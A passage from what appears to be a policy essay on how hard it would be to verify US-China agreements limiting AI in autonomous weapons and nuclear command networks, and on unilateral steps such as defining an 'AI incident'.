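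The promise Bessent described would be even harder to check. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether its next software update would let it fire on its own. The presence of a human would not prove much either, because an officer who approves a target every few seconds is involved only formally. Records of who decided what and how long they took would be better evidence, but no armed force is likely to show them to its main rival.

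Inspections also carry a military risk, because an inspector who learns how a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem by relying on their own satellites and promising not to interfere with each other's. A promise not to break into nuclear command networks might be checked in a similar way, with each country watching its own network for intruders. But a country might not be able to prove who the intruders were, and one who only wanted to read messages would look much like one preparing to block them.

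Some useful steps need no verification. China can build quieter submarines and more tunnels without American agreement, and the United States can choose not to use software that shortens a president's time to decide. The two governments could also define an "AI incident" without trusting each other or revealing much. Trump and Xi could do so when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
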